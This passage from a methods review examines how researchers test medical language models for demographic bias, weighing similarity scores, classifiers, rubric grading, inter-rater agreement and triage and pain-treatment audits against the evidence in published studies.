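The comparison is partly unfair to BERTScore, because Li and colleagues deliberately kept more of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs, which raised those pairs' scores. But a real answer to a patient also surrounds a wrong dose with text that is fine.

### What similarity means for a bias test

Two answers from a language model usually differ in wording throughout, even when they give the same advice. Their similarity score therefore mostly reflects ordinary rewording, and a change of treatment can be hard to distinguish from it. In *MEDEQUALQA*, the average similarity between pronoun versions was high, at 0.84 to 0.86, but in three of the four published pairs of answers, the model chose a different option for the two patients.

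In one pair, a three-year-old with wheezing on one side gets albuterol, an asthma drug, in the "she" version. In the "they" version, the child gets a bronchoscopy, a camera examination of the airways, to look for an inhaled object. The pronoun may not be the cause, since the first answer describes the chest X-ray as not shown and the second uses its findings, which suggests that the prompts probably differed in other ways too. Even so, such pairs were meant to be the least similar in the study, and the pairs researchers labelled by hand scored only about 0.1 below average.

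Some researchers use similarity to decide which answers to examine. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied mental health answers for patients who differed in gender, race and writing style. They removed answers with a similarity above 0.7 before searching the rest for omissions and differences in treatment. This saves work if similar answers give the same advice, but it could easily discard pairs in which a single word changes the treatment. More than 95 per cent of the pairs in *MEDEQUALQA* scored above 0.7, and so did "withhold" and "administer", although scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable.

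Low similarity is also hard to interpret. *Toward Revealing Nuanced Biases in Medical LLMs* (2025) used BERTScore to compare models' answers with the correct diagnoses. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.48 when the researchers changed the patient's age and gender, and 0.45 when they also changed the location. The drop could mean that some diagnoses were wrong, or that the model explained the same diagnoses in different words.

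Similarity scores also need a baseline, which comes from running the same prompt more than once. If two answers to the same man are, on average, as similar as an answer to a man and an answer to a woman, the scores show no sign of an effect of sex. A random sample of the most similar pairs is still worth reading, because answers with nearly the same wording can give opposite advice.

### Guessing the patient's group from the text

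A classifier test asks whether a program can tell which group of patients a text is about. It doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance which words matter, and it can combine many small differences. For answers from a language model, it has four steps:

1. Remove explicit markers of the group, such as names, pronouns and "woman".
2. Set some of the cases aside for testing. All versions of a case have to stay together, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising a case from its training data.
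3. Train the classifier to guess the group from the remaining texts.
4. Test it on the cases set aside.

The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair of texts, one from each group, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier that uses only word counts would treat the two emergency instructions as identical, so the test also needs one that takes word order into account.

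In the best-known example, which predates chatbots, Adam and colleagues applied the method to nurses' notes on 28,032 patients at one hospital and 29,807 at another. Their best model had an AUC of 0.83 at the first hospital and 0.78 at the second. Physicians did little better than chance and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

The result did not depend on a short list of words. When Adam and colleagues also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race at the first hospital, the AUC fell only to 0.73. At the second hospital, words such as "Baptist" and "kosher" were still among the strongest clues to race after they had removed neighbourhoods and area codes. A researcher who removes "woman" from a chatbot's answers could similarly overlook "your husband" or "gynaecologist".

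### Detectable is not the same as harmful

Adam and colleagues write that the model's ability to identify race is "not troubling on its own". The clues it used had very different implications:

- Sickle cell disease and asthma pointed to Black patients. Both are more common among Black people in the United States, so notes about them should mention these conditions more often.
- "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients. Nurses should record these signs for everyone, so the gap may mean that they were missing skin damage on darker skin.
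- "Difficult" pointed to Black patients at the first hospital. The phrase "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9 per cent of Black patients and 3.9 per cent of White patients, which may reflect nurses' attitudes. But "difficult stick", meaning that a vein is hard to reach with a needle, was also more common for Black patients, at 2.4 against 1.1 per cent.

All of these clues raise the same AUC, although one is medically justified, another may indicate missed care and the third mixes judgement with fact. Counterfactual pairs remove some of this ambiguity because both patients have the same illness. Even then, a classifier could tell women from men because the model recommends a pregnancy test only to women, which may be correct.

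The size of the AUC doesn't show how harmful a difference is either. Suppose a model ends every answer to a woman, but none to a man, with "Take care". The AUC would be 1, though the difference harms nobody. Suppose another model tells 2 per cent of women to stay at home when they need an ambulance, and its answers are otherwise indistinguishable. Even a classifier that caught all of those cases would have an AUC of only 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. With 100 answers in each group, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.04, so the test would flag the harmless model and miss the dangerous one. A grader would have to read the answers for their meaning to tell the two models apart.

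## Using clinicians or other models as graders

A clinician or another language model can grade whole answers for what they mean, so a missing warning can count even when two answers differ by only a few words. Either kind of grader needs a rubric, which is a written list of questions with fixed answer choices. Without a rubric, one grader might mark an answer down for its tone and another for its dosage.

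### Turning judgement into a rubric

The rubric that Pfohl and colleagues wrote for counterfactual pairs covers the ideal answers, the actual answers and any bias. Graders who report bias choose one or more of these kinds:

- The answer is inaccurate for some groups.
- It leaves out some groups' experiences.
- It uses stereotypes.
- It ignores outside causes of inequality, such as poor access to care.
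- It accepts a biased premise in the question.
- It could lead to some groups missing out on care or information.

In the earlier ibuprofen example, only the man's answer warned about black stools. A grader would say that the man and the woman should ideally get the same answer, that their actual answers differ in content, and that the woman could miss information.

Graders who know each patient's demographic group may find the bias they expect. The tester can reduce this risk by replacing group labels with "the patient" and shuffling the order of the two answers. But graders need to know the groups to judge whether the ideal answers would differ. One solution is to reveal the groups only after graders have listed the advice and warnings in each answer.

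### Why 97 per cent agreement can mean nothing

At least two people should grade every answer, so that the tester can see how far the verdict depends on the grader. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but this is misleading when bias is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader reported bias at their actual rate but chose which answers to flag at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

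In these invented examples, graders A and B each read 100 answers:

| | Both report bias | Only A does | Only B does | Neither does | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A never reports bias | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Both rarely report it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 95 | 97% | 93% | 0.56 |
| Both often report it | 49 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 97% | 50% | 0.94 |

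If grader A reports no bias in 100 answers and grader B reports it in three, they agree on 97 answers but on no case of bias. Their observed agreement is 0.97, and the agreement expected by chance is also 1 × 0.97 + 0 × 0.03 = 0.97. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.97)/(1 − 0.97) = 0.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to three or more graders. Randolph's kappa instead assumes that every answer choice is equally likely by chance, so it would be 0.94 in all three examples. The same graders can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on the measure. Pfohl and colleagues found generally modest agreement among their graders with Randolph's kappa and generally poor agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

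### EquityMedQA and its successors

Pfohl and colleagues also published EquityMedQA, seven sets of medical questions designed to bring out biased answers, with 4,619 examples. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public supplied 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers by Med-PaLM 2. The equity experts reported bias in 12.6 per cent of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0 per cent of answers to ordinary health questions.

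How often graders reported bias depended on who they were. For a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8 per cent of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0 per cent. Pfohl and colleagues found that members of the public reported more bias than either group of experts, and that younger people reported more than older ones. Experts could also miss plain errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported bias, so a majority vote would count that answer as unbiased.

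Later projects have tried to reduce the need for expert graders. *FairMedQA* (2025) has 4,806 pairs of questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question has a fixed correct answer, so software can grade the responses, but this doesn't work for the open-ended advice patients usually ask for. *Toward Revealing Nuanced Biases in Medical LLMs* reuses EquityMedQA questions and uses models to check that altered versions still make medical sense.

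*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to grade 22 models' answers about women's health. Depending on the model, 78 to 93 per cent of answers passed the criterion for avoiding biased language, but only 0.7 to 19.1 per cent passed the one for considering social circumstances, such as income and insurance. The second range may be too low, because the main grader had to fail any answer that did not clearly meet the criterion, and some questions were purely factual, such as one about the diagnostic criteria for polycystic ovary syndrome. The two graders agreed on 91.7 per cent of their equity verdicts, but kappa was only 0.153.

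### Three doctors and 84 pairs of answers

Akhras and colleagues applied the counterfactual rubric to palliative care, in a dataset first released in 2025. They asked GPT-4o 84 pairs of questions in July 2024. In one pair, they asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, aged 30 in one version and 90 in the other. Other pairs changed the patient's ethnicity or diagnosis, or several attributes at once. Three palliative care doctors, two in Montreal and one in London, attended a joint training session, then graded every pair independently.

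The doctors, who wanted the same answer for both patients in 91 per cent of their ratings, reported bias in 26 per cent, most often because an answer could lead to a patient missing out on care or information. But the total hides large differences between the doctors. Their individual rates below follow from the figures for each area of care in the preprint by Akhras and colleagues:

| Who reported bias | Share of the 84 pairs |
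| --- | --- |
| Doctor 1 | 23% |
| Doctor 2 | 15% |
| Doctor 3 | 39% |
| At least two doctors | 15% |
| At least one doctor | 57% |

If the doctors had picked pairs at random at their individual rates, 16 per cent of pairs would have been picked by at least two of them and 60 per cent by at least one. The real figures are almost the same, and kappa for the presence of bias was only 0.09. The doctors therefore hardly agreed on which pairs were biased, and the rate of 26 per cent depends as much on these three doctors as on GPT-4o.

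The three doctors disagreed most about age. When only the patient's age changed, Doctor 3 reported bias in half the pairs, Doctor 1 in 8 per cent and Doctor 2 in none. Doctors often start frail older patients on lower doses of opioids, so the three may have disagreed about which differences were fair. They agreed more (kappa 0.35) when they graded single answers to 100 loaded questions, such as why all Black patients want to die in hospital.

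Low agreement doesn't mean that the answers were free of bias. All three doctors reported bias in a pair of answers about a White and a Hispanic patient who were dying in pain. GPT-4o recommended opioids for both. For the White patient, it named three drugs and explained how to adjust the dose. For the Hispanic patient, it named no drugs and instead advised the doctor to consider cultural factors and possible fears of addiction, and to make sure that the patient felt "heard and respected". A sentiment tool could easily rate the second answer as kinder, although it contains less of the information a doctor needs to treat the pain.

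Even this difference could be due to chance, because Akhras and colleagues had only one answer to each question graded. The doctors never compared two answers about the same patient, which would have shown how often they report bias when the patient hasn't changed. The researchers generated three more answers to each question, and the embeddings of repeated answers had an average similarity of about 0.95. But two answers can be that similar even when one leaves out an instruction about the dose.

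### Hundreds of thousands of grades

The three doctors graded 252 pairs between them. Liu and colleagues had language models make 684,000 evaluations of about 29,000 answers to mental health questions. At one evaluation a minute, a person would need nearly six working years to do the same. The models checked for errors or omissions in some evaluations and, in others, recorded whether the answer recommended self-care at home, a visit to a clinic, or a resource such as a test or a specialist referral.

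The average kappa between graders was 0.118 for these recommendations, and one poor grader, Llama 3, was responsible for much of that low average. Llama and OLMo 2 agreed on 97.58 per cent of answers about tests and referrals, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly all the verdicts were "no" and they disagreed on the exceptions. They agreed on only 31 per cent of answers about self-care because Llama marked almost everything "yes". OLMo and a third grader, Qwen 2.5, agreed on 79 per cent of the self-care answers, with a kappa of 0.48.

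Changing the grader could also reverse a conclusion. Among answers written by Llama, OLMo marked more as recommending a clinic visit when the patient's question lacked detail than when it was detailed, while Qwen marked fewer. Both differences were statistically significant, although the two models graded the same answers. Grading more answers would not resolve the disagreement, because a grader that counts "talk to someone you trust" as a clinic visit would keep doing so.

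Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in recommendations by gender or race. They advise using several models as graders and publishing how well the graders agree. Their three main graders had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so larger models might agree more often.

A clear question also helps graders agree. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models judged by majority vote whether a chatbot had given in to a simulated emergency patient. Their verdicts matched those of two clinicians almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94 on 95 conversations. But the models never used the label for avoiding the issue, which one clinician gave to 5 per cent of the conversations and the other to 11 per cent.

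### When GPT and Claude grade empathy

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 as graders. Each model graded all 312 explanations the two had written, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 3 for empathy. Neither model graded clarity.

Scores for cognitive empathy, or understanding the patient's feelings, were high for nearly every group. Scores for affective empathy, or sharing those feelings, varied more. The table shows differences in average affective scores, with asterisks for statistically significant effects:

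| | Claude's texts, graded by Claude | Claude's texts, graded by GPT | GPT's texts, graded by Claude | GPT's texts, graded by GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women minus men | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Youngest and oldest minus middle-aged | 0.03 | 0.26* | 0.17 | 0.26* |
| High school minus medical degree | 0.46* | 0.50* | 0.08 | 0.30* |
| Diagnosis with the lowest score | heart disease* | heart disease* | obesity* | heart disease* |

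Gender had no significant effect with either grader, and diagnosis had an effect with both. Age had a significant effect only when GPT graded. For Claude's texts, the age effect clearly depended on the grader, at 0.26 with GPT and 0.03 with Claude. For GPT's texts, the age effects were 0.26 with GPT and 0.17 with Claude, close enough that both graders' scores may reflect the same pattern. The education effect in GPT's texts also fell from 0.30 to 0.08 when Claude graded instead of GPT.

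These effects are not necessarily bias, since more sympathy for someone with an incurable disease may be appropriate. Age and diagnosis also overlap, because every child in the study had obesity and every patient with Alzheimer's disease was 70 or 85.

Both graders gave higher scores to GPT's texts than to Claude's, GPT by 0.33 points and Claude by 0.26. Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT inflates the scores of its own texts and Claude deflates its own. The simplest explanation, however, is that GPT wrote more empathetically, which leaves less than 0.1 points for self-preference. A clearer problem is that the graders often disagreed about which texts were empathetic. Their affective scores correlated at 0.46 for Claude's texts and 0.28 for GPT's.

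Four members of the research team also graded some of GPT's texts. They rated those for African women as less affectively empathetic than those for European women (P = .029). Neither model's scores differed significantly between the two groups (P = .14 and .08). This is thin evidence that human grading detects a bias that model grading misses, because both models' scores leaned the same way and the human result would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons in that analysis.

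### Choosing and checking a grader

How much clinicians agree with each other limits how closely a model grader can be expected to match them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of medical tests on which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43). Measured agreement also depends on how the experts' judgements are used for comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model grader that agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent.

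A model grader may also have learned the same stereotypes as the model it grades, especially if both come from the same developer, and so may fail to flag them. Of the 49 studies reviewed by Li and Akhtar's team, only one tested for demographic bias, and 13 involved no human experts.

Adding more model graders doesn't fix errors they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when judging whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. Agreement with that clinician (kappa) was 0.30 when two of the four votes were enough to pass an answer and 0.56 when all four were required, though both figures are imprecise because there were only 50 items. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately for each criterion, since it may be reliable on one and not on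 another.

A fallible model grader can still save clinicians time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs are biased, and a model finds 16 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 pairs. Reporting all 65 flagged pairs as biased would give a rate of 6.5 per cent, more than three times the true rate of 2 per cent. But clinicians could review those 65 pairs instead of all 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because the model missed four biased pairs.

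Before relying on any grader, a researcher can mix test pairs in with the answers to be graded. Deleting a warning from one answer in a pair shows whether the grader notices omissions, and pairing two answers to the same prompt shows how often it reports bias when the patient is the same. Swapping the group labels on a pair while leaving the advice unchanged shows whether the grader favours one group.

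## Testing the recommendation itself

A test for recommendation bias can avoid most disputes between graders by making the model choose from a fixed list. If the options are "today" and "this month", software can compare the choices for a male and a female patient without interpreting prose. Some researchers using such tests report that models change their advice with the patient's race or sex, while others find no reliable difference in more than a thousand comparisons.

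### Turning advice into a choice

The prompt usually lists the possible answers. For their pain audit, Young and Matthews used Q-Pain, a public set of cases written by a clinician. One case ends with the question of whether to offer the patient intravenous hydromorphone, an opioid, and whether the dose should be low (0.5 mg) or high (1 mg). The model had to return a pain rating from 0 to 10, a yes or no, a dose and a one-sentence explanation in a fixed format. Across the study, only 70 of 58,080 answers were unusable.

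In US emergency departments, most triage nurses use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent), so a researcher can ask the model to assign a level.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a person or another model extract the advice. This is closer to what a patient would receive, but it brings back the disagreements between graders. A fixed list of answers misses any difference that isn't among its options. The Q-Pain answers, for example, don't show whether a model would make one patient wait longer for the drug.

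### Flip rate, direction and distance

The simplest result is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the recommendation changes when the patient's attribute changes. It doesn't show which patient got the more urgent care. For that, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, calculate the change in level:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \hat{y}_{ij} - \hat{y}_{i0}$$

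Here $\hat{y}_{i0}$ is the level for case $i$ without any added detail, and $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the level after adding detail $j$, such as the patient's race. Level 5 is the least urgent, so a positive change means less urgent care. The undertriage shift is the share of positive changes, and the overtriage shift is the share of negative changes.

These shifts are differences between two answers from the same model. Strictly, undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than a clinical reference does, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. The distinction matters in this invented example, where nurses rated all 200 patients in 100 pairs at level 3. Four models each give level 3 to both patients in 80 pairs and give the two patients different levels in the other 20, so every model has a flip rate of 20 per cent.

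| Model | Levels in the 20 pairs that differ | Who gets the less urgent level | Errors against the nurses' rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Man 3, woman 4 | The woman, 20 times | 20 women undertriaged |
| B | Man 3, woman 2 | The man, 20 times | 20 women overtriaged |
| C | Man 2, woman 3 | The woman, 20 times | 20 men overtriaged |
| D | Man 3, woman 4 in ten pairs; man 4, woman 3 in ten | Each, 10 times | 10 women and 10 men undertriaged |

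Model A makes women wait too long, while model B moves them ahead of people who are just as ill. The direction of the flips distinguishes A from B but not A from C, because A and C both give the woman the less urgent level. Only the nurses' rating shows that C gives women the right level and men one that is too urgent.

The reference ratings can be biased too. If nurses habitually underrated women's chest pain, a model that copied them would look accurate. Flip rate and direction don't depend on the nurses' ratings, so a good test reports both along with accuracy.

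### Evidence that the patient's group changes the advice

Early chatbots produced some striking differences between racial and ethnic groups. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 200 patients from published case reports and wrote versions of each case describing the patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then wrote a full medical report for every version, including treatment, expected cost and length of hospital stay.

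GPT-3.5 projected higher costs for the white patient in 59 per cent of comparisons with the Black patient, and a longer stay in 58.5 per cent. Team members who read the reports found clearly better treatment for the white patient in 11 of the 200 cases. In one example, white patients with cancer got surgery and Black patients got conservative care. GPT-4's cost projections were more balanced, but it still tended to predict longer stays for white patients.

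Yang and colleagues based their significance tests on 4,000 responses per comparison, although these came from only 200 patients. All the published percentages are multiples of half a per cent, which suggests that they are shares of the 200 patients. If so, the cost result is 118 patients against 82, with a P value of about .01, so it probably isn't due to chance. But a model that had learned that US hospitals spend less on Black patients could predict lower costs for them without recommending worse care. The treatment differences are more direct evidence of recommendation bias, but there are only 11.

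The largest study, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), was led by Omar, who also led the review of 24 studies described earlier. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, with 32 versions of each. The models produced 1.7 million outputs about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. According to Aljohani and colleagues, the advice differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification. With so many outputs, statistical significance alone doesn't show that these differences are large enough to matter.

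For gender, the most detailed evidence comes from *EQUITRIAGE*, the triage audit by Young and Matthews. They asked five models for the urgency level of 9,346 patients and of the same patients with the gender and first name swapped. The last two columns below follow from the published flip rates and ratios:

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
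| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

DeepSeek and Mistral had nearly the same flip rate, but only DeepSeek clearly favoured men. The gap between men and women was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level 91 times and the man only 10 times. The same ratio for Gemini was 4.8 to 1. Heart disease is more common in men at most ages, so the models may be reflecting a real difference in risk. But a woman with the same symptoms and vital signs needs to be checked for a heart attack just as quickly.

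Gemini's gap also grew with age. Among patients aged 18 to 44, it gave the less urgent level slightly more often to men than to women, but from age 65 it gave that level to women 2.1 times as often as to men. This reverses a well-known hospital pattern, in which the excess risk of dying after a heart attack is greatest for younger women. An audit that looked only for known human biases could easily miss Gemini's gap.

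Comparing outcomes for real men and women would also have missed DeepSeek's bias. At each urgency level DeepSeek assigned, the shares of men and women who were later admitted to hospital, transferred or died differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet changing the patient from a man to a woman often lowered the urgency level DeepSeek assigned.

All five models also made errors unrelated to gender. Nurses had put 16.8 per cent of the patients at level 1. Gemini put only 1.6 per cent there and gave most of the others level 2, which would be unsafe even if it treated men and women equally.

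### How much of the change is instability?

Young and Matthews chose 5 per cent in advance as the flip rate that random variation could explain, and all five models exceeded it. But their own data suggest that 5 per cent was too low for three of them. In a version meant as a remedy for bias, they removed the name, age and gender from both patients in a pair. That should leave two identical texts, so any remaining flips give a rough noise floor:

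| Model | Flip rate with gender swapped | Flip rate with identical texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano changed their ratings more often when the gender changed than when nothing did, so Nemotron's 43.8 per cent, the most alarming figure in the audit, is not evidence of gender bias. This baseline is approximate, because removing a patient's age may make the right level harder to decide and the answers less stable.

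DeepSeek is the important exception. Its flip rate was the same whether the texts were identical or had the gender swapped. Flips between identical texts went equally often each way, but when the gender was swapped, the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. This difference in direction is good evidence of bias that the flip rate does not show.

Instability may also explain why Gemini's bias against women disappeared when Young and Matthews changed only the gender words and kept the name. They ran these tests through a different provider and seem to have compared the answers with the original provider's. Every change they tried produced flips in 18 to 19 per cent of cases, even when they replaced one Black woman's name with another's. The switch of provider could have caused many of those flips, which would move the ratio closer to 1. It is therefore unclear whether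 Gemini's bias depends on the name.

In the paediatric audit, Aljohani and colleagues first measured stability directly. They ran ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, five times each on 352 real emergency visits by children. One model repeated all its answers in only 3.7 per cent of cases, and they dropped it from the bias tests. The others were almost perfectly stable. They then added a single line about the child's background and told the models to ignore such details unless they affected clinical urgency. These are some of the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B:

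| Added detail | Rating changed | Less urgent | More urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The figure is 19 per cent both for Black children and for children who speak English, so the figure for Black children alone doesn't show racial bias. Almost any added line seems to change some of this model's ratings. Decreases in urgency outnumbered increases by six cases for White children and by seven for Black children, a difference of one case in 352. The published shares don't show how often the White and Black versions of the same case got different ratings, because each was compared only with the version that had no added line.

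Housing had a much clearer effect. Stable and unstable housing changed almost the same share of ratings, but in opposite directions, as with models A and B in the invented example. Urgency ratings for children without stable housing mostly went up. Some clinicians might defend this as caution, but the model had instructions not to do it.

The other models varied widely. Demographic details changed 4.6 per cent of ratings from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani's team had further trained on triage cases, and 71.7 per cent of ratings from one version of MedGemma, Google's medical model. A model that ignored all added text would also look fair, so the researchers tested the effect of adding real warning signs. The team's Qwen model still used this medical information, raising the urgency in every case when the added line described a seizure and in 90 per cent of cases when it described severe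 pain.

When researchers run many tests, chance can also produce differences, even in a stable model. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology puzzles. Each puzzle had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The models diagnosed them from either written findings or images.

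Horiuchi and colleagues made 288 comparisons of diagnostic accuracy, found 14 significant differences, and concluded that the models are biased by race and sex. But at the usual threshold of .05, 288 comparisons would produce 14.4 significant differences on average even if the models had no bias. They chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, so as not to miss a possible bias, and acknowledge that this may exaggerate the result. Diagnoses were less accurate for Black patients in four of the ten significant racial differences, but ten results are too few to establish a pattern.

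GPT-5's accuracy with written findings was between 80.5 and 82.3 per cent across all eight patients and three prompts. That is reassuring about diagnosis, but two patients with the same diagnosis can still get different treatment.

### Pain treatment: the strongest null result

The pain audit of November 2026 is the most careful of these studies, and its main result is negative. It concerns a decision in which human bias is well documented. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45 per cent of women with acute abdominal pain received an opioid, compared with 56 per cent of men who reported similar pain. In another, half of the White medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

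Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in the model, how much it reasoned before answering, or the software that ran it. Every case had eight versions, for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They used the White man as the baseline for the other seven patients. One set of tests identified patients with an explicit demographic label, and another used a name.

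None of the 1,386 differences tested survived correction for the false discovery rate. Of these, 714 came from the 50 Q-Pain cases, with 17 configurations, two cues, seven patients and three outcomes (pain rating, opioid offered and high dose). The other 672 came from six cases that the researchers drafted with Claude. These six cases contribute little to the result, because a test on six cases can't give a P value below .031, which is too high to survive the correction. The published P values imply that none of the 714 Q-Pain differences would have survived even if they had been corrected separately.

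Equivalence tests on the Q-Pain cases show how large a difference could remain:

| Outcome | Main margin | Comparisons within it | Stricter margin | Comparisons within it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 of 238 | 0.25 points | 237 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

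The result for pain ratings is strong, because a quarter of a point is an eighth of the change that counts as clinically important. The opioid results are weaker. The margins would have to be about 16 percentage points to cover every comparison, and on the six drafted cases the data could not rule out differences of about 20 points. The human gap between men and women was 11 points, so the audit rules out a gap of that size in most configurations but not all.

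Whether a model offered an opioid was also a limited measure of bias. Nine of the 17 configurations offered one to the White man in at least 95 per cent of answers, so they could offer one to other patients only slightly more often. In all 50 cases the clinician's answer was to give the low dose, so the cases can't show whether a model would wrongly refuse opioids to some patients if the set included others who should be refused.

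Young and Matthews also applied a milder correction, separately for each set of seven comparisons. Six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than White men's and, with reasoning switched on, offered them an opioid 10 percentage points more often. The six differences came from five of the 102 sets, and chance alone could produce false positives in up to about five sets. It is harder to explain by chance why all six favour Black patients, but the comparisons in a set share the same White man's answers, so their results tend to shift in the same direction.

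The differences between models were much larger. For the same 50 cases, Google's Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for the White man in 6 per cent of answers, and Meta's Llama 3.2 did so in 93 per cent. Even two copies of Gemma 3 differed. A compressed copy on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose in 6 per cent of answers, and a full-precision copy from a commercial provider did so in 31 per cent. The two copies also ran on different software, so compression may not be the cause.

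Switching on reasoning also changed the advice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then rated pain more than a third of a point higher but offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Someone who checked only the pain ratings would have expected more generous treatment. Young and Matthews conclude that an audit of one configuration doesn't certify another, and the gap between the two copies of Gemma is good evidence for that.

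### Why the results conflict

Some of the positive results are no stronger than chance would produce. The radiology findings are about as numerous as the expected false positives, and Nemotron changes its answer more often when the texts are identical than when the patient's demographics differ. The remaining positive results are DeepSeek's bias against women in triage, the differences in GPT-3.5's cost estimates, and the effect of housing on how urgently children's cases are rated.

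The task probably explains some of what remains. A patient's group can change a decision only when the medical facts leave it open. In the pain audit, the case accounted for 79 to 99 per cent of the variation in each configuration's Q-Pain ratings. The triage decisions were less clear-cut, since even the best model chose the same level as the nurse in only 44 per cent of cases. Chest pain may also prompt assumptions about men's and women's hearts that a broken leg would not.

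Results also depend on which attribute is tested. Young and Matthews describe another 2026 triage study, by Jarrett and colleagues, in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about homelessness. A study of one attribute therefore can't rule out bias on another. Results can also depend on whether the prompt states the attribute or implies it with a name. All six surviving differences in the pain audit came from explicit labels, although with names DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men differed by almost as much.

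Asking a model to rate patients rather than rank them can change the result of a bias test, even when the patients are the same. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the name. According to Young and Matthews, none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking had about as large an effect as changing the name.

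For example, a model that rates patients one at a time might give both Emily and Lakisha level 3. If asked which patient to see first, it has to pick one, so a preference too slight to change a rating could decide every case. The model might also pick whichever name is listed first, which would look like racial bias if the tester always listed Emily first. Neither format is more correct in general. A test should use ranking if the hospital's software will rank patients, and it should shuffle their order.

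Findings differ on whether asking a model to reason reduces bias. Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant differences when the models reasoned step by step, and suggest that such reasoning reduces bias. In the triage audit by Young and Matthews, a similar instruction raised the flip rate of four models, including DeepSeek's, which rose from 12.0 to 57.5 per cent. Gemini's flip rate did not change, but only because Gemini then put 93 per cent of patients at level 1.

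An instruction to ignore demographics also backfired in two models, raising GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rate from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent. Young and Matthews say the instruction made the model more sensitive to gender. But they did not measure the noise floor with either instruction, so the longer prompts may simply have made the answers less stable.

### When the patient's writing style changes the advice

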